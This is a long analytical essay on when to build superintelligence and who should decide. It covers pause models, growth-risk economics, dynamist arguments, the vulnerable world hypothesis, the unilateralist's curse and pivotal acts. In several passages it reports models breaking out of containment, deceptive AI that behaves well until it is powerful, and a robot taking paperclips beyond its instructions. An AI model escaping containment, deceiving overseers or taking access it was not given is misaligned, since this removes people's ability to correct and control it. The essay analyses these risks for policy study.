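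Bostrom then changes how people value the extra years. With a discount rate, distant centuries count for less, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight, so it is usually best to wait longer. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, waiting postpones something better and the delay shrinks again. Lastly, he allows for diminishing returns, meaning that ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. Few people, he observes, would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. His formulas give these delays:

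| What people value | Risk 20%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life equally | 8 months | 9 years | None |
| Future years less, at 3% a year | 2½ years | 11 years | 29 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 7 years | None |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra life | About 1 year | About 8 years | About 4 years |

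Bostrom concludes that these changes leave the basic result intact. That is fair when safety improves at a moderate rate. When it improves slowly, the best delay can range from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value the distant future. Nobody has special expertise on that question.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right life expectancy, but it means that about 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times as many as Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day implies. With the actual rate of about 0.75%, the same rule leads to a launch when the risk has fallen to 6% instead of 19%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 11 years rather than eight months, or somewhat less, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. After this correction, the argument for waiting years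 rather than centuries still holds, but the argument for launching within months mostly does not.

### Move fast, then pause

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up sharply once developers had a system ready to deploy, because researchers could then study that system and use it to help with their work, instead of guessing from weaker models. In his scenarios, they reduce the risk by 70% a year for the first weeks or months and by 25% a year for about a year after that. Then the easy problems run out and progress slows to 5% or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

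Suppose the fastest period lasts four months and people value the future as in the third row of the table. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause lasts about ten months and ends with a risk of about 12%. If the risk is 50%, the best pause lasts 16 months, and the developers then launch with a 25% chance of killing everyone. The pause is short, even though the system is still very dangerous, because further waiting would reduce the risk only slightly.

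On these assumptions, it can be worth hurrying towards the capability to reach the period of rapid learning sooner, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would by default be ready in five years, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

He also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy of testing the system and launching it only when the results are good enough. The tests he imagines are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. They still help, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. But this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

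The model has two weaknesses. First, the length of the pause depends on an assumed burst of safety progress, though the assumption is reasonable. Second, the model allows a catastrophe only at launch, so a finished superintelligence does no harm while researchers study it in the laboratory. But it might break out of containment, as weaker models have, during the pause meant to make it safe.

Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare a late pause to catching a falling knife, because mistiming it would be dangerous. Developers would have to recognize the right moment and stop just when the commercial reward was largest. Bostrom acknowledges that competition limits how long a leader can pause, and estimates that whoever is ahead now leads by a few months at most.

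### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programs if the rules exempt national security. Enforcement may require a powerful apparatus of control, and a temporary halt may become permanent. That could happen even without bad faith, because if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a little longer.

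Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of these dangers. An international ban with strict verification might keep the work from moving abroad, but it would be harder to lift because no country would still be developing the technology. Bostrom presents these as possibilities and attaches no probabilities to them. He also grants that even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for instance by attracting more money to safety research.

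A common argument for speed is that a pause could make later progress more abrupt. If a pause stops developers from training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, unused computing power builds up, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year and a pause lasts three years. The first model after the pause could use eight times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would first have built models with two and four times as much, and society would have had time to learn from each of them.

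This is a reason to worry about how quickly AI would change after a pause. It doesn't show that AI would be more capable at any given date than without the pause, because pausing adds no chips or ideas. A government that could enforce the pause could presumably also make developers scale up in steps afterwards, which would remove much of the danger. The argument is stronger against a long pause. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, consumer hardware eventually becomes powerful enough to run a dangerous model, and no government can then enforce any restrictions. The brief, late pause he prefers would leave much less computing power unused.

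### The people left out

Extinction would also prevent any future people from being born. Bostrom deliberately leaves these people out, which greatly affects the conclusion. In 2003 he argued that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile.

One reader suggested a more modest test, in which people living today would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, they could wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. So even people who care mostly about themselves and their contemporaries might reject Bostrom's timetable.

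In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause". If critics call his conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom does write that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He sets aside future generations and "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and stresses that nobody has full control over the timing. He told readers that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible people.

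Häggström has reason to fear that politicians will remember the comparison to surgery without its conditions. Bostrom's title does mention "existing people", and philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it. But although the abstract mentions the person-affecting view, it also states the comparison as a plain fact about superintelligence.

The comparison with surgery fails most clearly on consent, because surgeons normally need a patient's agreement before they operate. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects people's preferences. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

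Supporters of speed can reply that nobody has asked dying people whether they accept a ban, either. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off has a further reason to hurry. But exposing billions of people to a new danger without their agreement is still different from declining to attempt a rescue. A majority vote would make the decision to launch much easier to defend, but it would not remove that difference.

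### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison also assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He models the progress of safety research in great detail but treats a breakthrough in ageing research, which could overturn his conclusion, as a side case. In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would justify a longer wait but said it had been slow so far.

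*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, lists several alternatives to building superintelligence quickly. Researchers can pursue gene therapy and cancer vaccines with help from narrow AI systems rather than a general superintelligence. People can also have their brains preserved after death, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sick person has better odds with some combination of these than with a superintelligence built in haste. Brain preservation is the weakest option, since nobody has yet revived a preserved brain, and Bostrom notes that very few people have signed up for it. Narrow medical AI is a more serious alternative, although nobody knows how much it can achieve without the general abilities that make superintelligence dangerous.

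Their main objection is that rushing would lose the benefits. Both authors say it would be a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own. But they are convinced that a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone, including the patients it was meant to save, so they think a delay would not leave those patients worse off.

They disagree with Bostrom more about the numbers than about how to reason. If the present risk is 99% and research removes 1% of it a year, the best delay under his simplest model is about 35 years. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who accepts his whole method but shares their pessimism should therefore want a long delay. If they instead put the risk at 5%, they should usually want to launch at once, unless they expect safety research to move very fast.

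A safe superintelligence might also save fewer lives than hoped. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of AGI to do little to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. He assumes that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles, but if that took decades, many of the people haste is meant to save would die anyway.

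### How much risk is growth worth?

Superintelligence might make people much richer as well as healthier. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for that. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. But each year of using it brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Jones measures well-being with the function

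u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + log c when γ is 1. Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ is risk aversion, which also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises to g/δ, the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the value today is about 6.

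If growth (g) is 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction (δ) is 1%, g/δ is 10. With risk aversion (γ) at 1, people should then use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times as rich and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. American output per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. If δ is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, and people should switch the AI off immediately. Risk aversion matters just as much. With δ at 1% and γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the values of δ.

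He then supposes that the whole risk comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. This table shows the largest risk worth accepting, assuming that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
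| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The case for speed is much stronger if AI extends lives through better medicine than if it only makes people richer. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth is worth only a 7% risk. On Jones's scale, an average American's well-being is now 6 and can never exceed 7, however much they consume, and ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway. Longer life has no such ceiling, because people who already live well can enjoy more years of it. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raise the acceptable risk to more than 25%, even for cautious people.

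Giving more weight to later generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. The second result depends on adding up everyone's years of life, and people who also care whether humanity survives may reject it.

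Jones recognizes that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, whereas many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner caution in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that economists estimate γ from the choices of individuals, which may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity as a whole should accept.

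Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer, which he took up later in slides from July 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He starts from the American practice of valuing a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, from 0 to 2%, and about how well safety spending works. The best level of spending averaged 8% of national output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

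These figures place no value on future generations. So even someone who wants superintelligence soon, purely for their own benefit, has good reason to want far more spent on making it safe. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would also slow the build-up of unused computing power during a pause.

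## Does limited knowledge favour open experiment over central direction?

Jones, Gans and Bostrom all imagine somebody who can weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers and then choose a tax, a rate of adoption or a launch date for everyone. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for decades that nobody could know enough to do such a job well. On his view, humility is a reason to oppose central planning, and several writers on AI now defend open experiment on similar grounds. The argument holds as long as people can notice and correct their mistakes, which is less certain for superintelligence than for anything Hayek wrote about.

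### What a planner cannot know

As Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship has room in its hold. Each person has a little of this knowledge, nobody has all of it, and some of the pieces contradict each other. A central authority can't solve this by asking everyone to report what they know, because the facts may change before the figures arrive, and statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place, quality or timing, even though good decisions often depend on those differences.

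Prices overcome much of this problem. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) cites Hayek's example of tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin or switch to something else, although hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek accepted planning, but he wanted many people to do it, each using their own knowledge, instead of one authority planning for them all.

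Hayek returned to the subject in his Nobel prize lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), which Law & Liberty's *Knowledge’s Limits and a Nobel Economist’s Humility* describes as an expansion of his earlier work on knowledge. He blamed economists for the inflation of the time, because they had advised governments to steer employment by managing total demand. They could measure total demand, so they treated it as the cause that mattered and neglected causes that nobody could measure. He thought that in anything as complex as an economy, people can predict general patterns but seldom particular outcomes. He therefore wanted governments to provide good conditions for growth, as a gardener does, rather than shape the result, as a craftsman does.

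AI regulators also tend to rely on what they can measure. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the example of California's SB 1047 bill, which would have imposed safety tests on models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model nearly as good as the best for a reported $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them.

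Hayek's argument is weaker when prices leave something out. Tin becomes more expensive when it is scarce because its buyers have to pay for it. A developer that exposes strangers to a small risk of catastrophe doesn't pay for that risk, so no price reflects it, as with the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Hayek accepted rules for some such cases. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a government could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions, without damaging competition. Such a rule requires far less knowledge than running the chemical industry.

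### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applies similar reasoning to new technologies under the name permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free by default to try out new products and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a strong case that serious harm will follow. Society can deal with lesser problems as they come up, through the courts, competition and changing habits. This reverses the burden of proof in the strong precautionary principle. It also makes some mistakes easier to find, because regulators will hear about products they wrongly approve but may never learn what a wrongly rejected product would have done.

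In her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, the journalist Virginia Postrel calls this wider outlook dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", and contrasts it with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Supporters of stasis may accept growth, but according to AEI's *Progress and Its Enemies*, they want it to come through a known and predictable process, which leads them to hand decisions to experts.

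Dynamists also want rules, but of a different kind. Postrel's rules let people act on their own knowledge, and they apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways. They allow commitments that others can understand and enforce, and they protect criticism, competition and feedback. They also let groups set up competing sets of more specific rules. Contract law fits this description well, while a board that must approve each new use of a product does not.

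### A dynamist view of AI safety

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, read Postrel's book at Thierer's recommendation and found that it explained the quarrels over AI safety. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she says that critics are wrong to call safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of risk, since many advocates love new technology and think like investors who back long shots. She suggests that the critics are annoyed because some of the advocates' proposals are what Postrel calls "stasist".

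Toner's examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be safer, and the efforts to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. She also cites the short-lived push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. She helped to run two workshops on licensing that August, where the conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least then. She particularly dislikes Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some inventions would destroy civilization unless governments watched everyone constantly. Toner thinks that if such inventions exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She expects that many dangerous inventions are less extreme and that their harm will depend on how society handles them. People who prepare only for the extreme kind overlook the damage their solutions would do if no such inventions exist.

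She doesn't conclude that developers should do as they like. She argues that human agency is a core part of dynamism, so an economy of inventive machines would not count as dynamic if people were dead or powerless. People could lose their agency if AI took over, if some people used AI to seize and keep power, or if humanity gradually gave up the ability to steer its own future. Preventing an AI takeover by concentrating power in a few hands would therefore also be a failure.

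Toner admits she doesn't really have solutions, but she lists measures that suit a dynamist, including transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent auditors and the open release of models, with some precautions for the most advanced. These would help more people find and report problems. But they wouldn't stop a developer who knew of a grave danger and carried on, unless somebody had the authority to act on what the auditors found.

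### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring a sudden emergency. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. AI methods can improve suddenly, but people then have to turn them into products and reorganize their work around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a point close to Hayek's about dispersed knowledge. They argue that much of the knowledge in organizations is unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn separately in each industry.

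They reject non-proliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many people already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. If most companies relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through machines running Windows. A government that relied mainly on restricting access would have little protection if somebody stole a model.

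Narayanan and Kapoor would rather aim for resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and keep working. Their example is phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a marketer or a thief, so the main defences should be email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether or not an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the materials and equipment an attacker needs. They also favour early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, which would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong.

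Other parts of their programme might do harm if their assumptions are wrong. They acknowledge that promoting open models and dividing oversight among several regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures "cautiously", and advise governments to be ready to change course. In their view, nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer policies that do little damage if the assumptions behind them are false. Early-warning systems easily meet that standard, but releasing the most capable models openly may not, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

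*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the main claim of *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that a technology whose effects are gradual at first need not go on to resemble earlier ones. But it accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because AI is abnormal and defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell says the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and the loss of jobs.

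### Building the defences first

Buterin set out a third version in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to speed up particular kinds, those that make defence easier than attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He calls this form of differential technology development defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin thinks the two aims belong together because, where attack is easy, people are in constant danger, and somebody may offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently.

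He illustrates the idea with an imaginary virus in 2042. People update their pocket air testers to detect it, and medical facilities everywhere can expect open-source instructions for a vaccine within weeks. Filters and ventilation already slow the spread of disease. About 60% of people follow the basic advice to put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected. The outbreak dies out in two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

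As a made-up example, suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that clean air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that prevent two-thirds of the infections they would otherwise cause, the number falls by another 40%, to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Without clean air, the same precautions would only reduce it to 1.8, and the outbreak would grow. So a well-prepared society can cope even if many people ignore the advice.

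Buterin also favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact (such as their age) without revealing the data behind it, and monitoring waste water for disease. To help people judge what is true, he supports prediction markets, where the prices of bets indicate how likely an event is, and Community Notes, which lets social network users add corrections to misleading posts. He would build AI as a tool that responds to its user rather than as a highly autonomous agent.

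He found one objection compelling. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't time to build all this, and someone must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability, mainly for users, but also for the companies that build and deploy AI. More unusually, he suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

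If liability proved too weak, he would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it unless three international bodies all sign a permit each week. By refusing to sign, they could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The permit would cover all the hardware or none, so nobody could use it to stop a rival while carrying on themselves.

This is a kind of central direction, even though its author distrusts central power. Any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI, and each would need to recognize when the danger justified doing so. But their task would be much narrower than a planner's, because each would make only one yes-or-no decision and have no say over who builds what.

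### Small, visible and correctable mistakes

Toner, Buterin, and Narayanan and Kapoor all rely on people learning from mistakes. This works only if a mistake is small enough for people to survive, visible enough for them to trace its cause, and possible to correct afterwards.

Self-driving cars have met these conditions fairly well. Developers spent more than two decades testing them in increasingly realistic conditions. A crash could kill people, but only a few at a time, and it was usually clear whose car was at fault. Regulators kept the rules light but could revoke a company's licence. They revoked the licence of Cruise, which had expanded aggressively, and it fell behind the more careful Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that Cruise's poor safety contributed to its failure. The case supports trial and error, but the companies depended on licences that they could lose, so they were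 not experimenting entirely without permission.

Nuclear power shows how one large accident can set back a technology. In 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. The explosion and fire spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums the following year, and Italy soon closed its plants. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such backlashes are widely thought to have severely limited what the technology could achieve. Engineers learned a good deal from the accident, but Italy no longer had plants where they could apply it. Anyone who hopes for decades of free experiment with AI therefore has a strong interest in preventing the first disaster.

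Small mistakes can also be hard to see. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that market forces have arguably failed to make social media safe. When a car crashes, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do. Meanwhile, TikTok's success has pushed its competitors to rely more on these algorithms.

### When a mistake is final, fast or hidden

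Open experiment means more attempts, and so more chances of a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose that ten developers each have a 2% chance of building a system that escapes human control for good. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 18%. A single developer would not necessarily be safer, because without rivals or outside critics it might become careless enough to push its own risk above 18%. It would also hold the kind of power that worries Toner and Buterin.

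Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI may be zero, and that research could help settle the question. They also expect organizations to give an AI system important work only after it has done well at less important tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Sensible organizations do behave this way, but these precautions offer less protection against a system that takes access nobody gave it, as the models that broke out of containment did.

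Harms that spread quickly leave less time to learn. If a computer worm doubles its reach every hour and defenders need a day to stop it, it spreads from one machine to about 17 million. If they need half a day, it reaches about 4,000. Early warning and quick repairs are therefore extremely valuable, which supports the case for resilience. But defenders must have them ready before the attack.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders eventually coped by improving software, repairing flaws faster and paying people who reported them, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years,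 and they have become important to defenders. This is a good precedent for cyberattacks, because people can usually repair or replace a damaged computer, but a much weaker one for an engineered pandemic, which might kill many people before defences improved.

Tests can miss mistakes. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which did not help find patients whom doctors had overlooked. The failure came to light because patients developed sepsis whether or not the tool had predicted it.

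A deceptive AI system would be harder to catch, since it might behave well until it had enough power to do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a system, use other AI to detect deception, and add safeguards that don't depend on the system's honesty. These advantages will last only if detection methods improve as fast as the systems do; otherwise, the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

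### Changes of view in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, but they have become less dismissive of restrictions. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject non-proliferation. In their 2026 essay they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, because AI could once again give attackers an advantage and put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. They also think voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. But they expect restrictions to provide a few extra months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

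They would demand a stronger justification for any measure that acts before there is clear evidence of harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the American government's past attempts to restrict encryption software, during which it criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later policy changes undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

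Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have invested so little in resilience because it requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is an awkward admission for critics of central control, because their alternative seems to need a more capable government than the policy they oppose.

Buterin's view has changed more, though some of his recent statements continue his earlier themes. In February he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meant to protect people without taking away their freedom. But on 8 November Buterin came out in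 favour of slowing the construction of huge AI data centres, days after voters in ten American states had decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports his three reasons. Better algorithms will let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. People need the extra time to protect themselves against cyberattacks and biological threats. Science depends on much besides AI, so delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less.

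This fits Buterin's concern for defence, and Frances thinks it fits what he has argued since 2023. But in January 2025 he wrote that the downside of delaying technology was "hard to overstate", and he reserved large cuts in computing power for a critical moment. He now supports a milder slowdown without waiting for such a moment, and thinks it would have little downside. His first reason also limits what the slowdown could achieve. If algorithms make up for the missing data centres, it would delay dangerous capabilities by at most about two years. The benefit would depend on what people did with that time, and Kapoor and Narayanan say governments still have a lot of work to do on the defences.

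## What is the case for one state, company or treaty taking decisive control?

The main argument for decisive control is that somebody must be able to stop any reckless project if a single one could kill everyone. A slowdown that most developers respect does not stop the ones who ignore it. Stronger defences may be enough if society could survive the harm those developers might do, but not if the harm could kill everyone. Supporters of decisive control disagree about whether the controller should build superintelligence first or make sure that nobody builds it.

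### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't uninvent a technology.

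He illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments, but somebody elsewhere would soon make the same discovery. Even if it confiscated glass and batteries and searched homes, a few people would still destroy cities.

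Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

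If one person in a million had such motives, that would be about 8,000 people. A police force that stopped 99% of them would be extraordinarily good by present standards, but would still miss 80. Bostrom therefore thinks that general protection against black balls would require constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

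Frontier AI is not yet as easy to make as the weapon built from a battery and sheets of glass. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government would need to watch data centres rather than people's homes. For now, AI is closer to real nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess. It is unclear how long this will last, because cheaper training methods would gradually bring the technology within reach of more people.

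### When any one of several can go ahead

Dispersed decisions can go wrong even if everybody means well. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few could do little harm and released a dozen or two. Their descendants devastated large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such mistakes are common. When each of several agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, the step is taken if the most optimistic agent favours it, even if all the others think it unwise.

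In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of the step with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With twenty actors, it is 88%. In this model, all the actors are trying to serve the common good, so commercial or military rivalry would add to the risk.

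The formula also assumes that the actors make independent mistakes. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so they may make the same mistakes. If whenever one misjudged a risk they all did, the probability would stay at 10% regardless of the number of developers. The true probability for the frontier developers presumably lies between 10% and the formula's result, but nobody has measured it.

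The curse is a better argument for joint decisions than for a single decision-maker. If one of the five actors decides for all of them, the chance of a mistake is 10%, but if they vote and need three votes to proceed, it is less than 1%, provided their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that letting the tallest member of the group decide would remove the bias towards action but would not correct that member's errors, whereas a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. But a vote works only if the losers obey it, so people who take the curse seriously usually end up discussing enforcement.

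Actors who know about the curse can also allow for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, four well-informed agents estimate a project's value, and their estimates are typically off by 1. They should act only on estimates above 1, instead of on any estimate above zero. The chance that they carry out a project with a true value of −1 then falls from 50% to 9%, and they would still carry out one worth +1 about 94% of the time. So if every agent is humble, humility alone can prevent many of the mistakes that a central authority would prevent. But a developer who expects its rivals to ignore the rule gains little by following it.

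The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block a step. If a safe and beneficial system needed the approval of five governments, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 41% chance that at least one refused and the world lost the system. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it helped. A simpler reply for superintelligence is that the historical record cannot include a mistake that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

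### Winning first

One project could stop all the others by building AGI first and using it to block them. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that whoever first builds an aligned AGI has to perform a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He used it to show roughly how much power the task would take, and said he would not do it.

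The mathematician Andrew Critch had criticized such plans in April of that year, a couple of months before Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that intending to perform a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A company that plans to disable everyone else's computers gives other companies and governments good reason to fear it, and they may respond by racing or spying. Its own employees have reason to distrust one another, since a few of them would gain power over the world. Critch thought the builders did not have to act alone. They could, for example, show the rest of the world the evidence of danger and let governments respond.

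A defender of pivotal acts can answer that governments may respond too late or not at all. Events in 2026 support both sides a little. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed industry warnings and reports of models breaking out of containment, but introducing a bill is much easier than halting a training run. Critch's objection still applies if governments are slow, because a secret plan to override them makes a conflict more likely.

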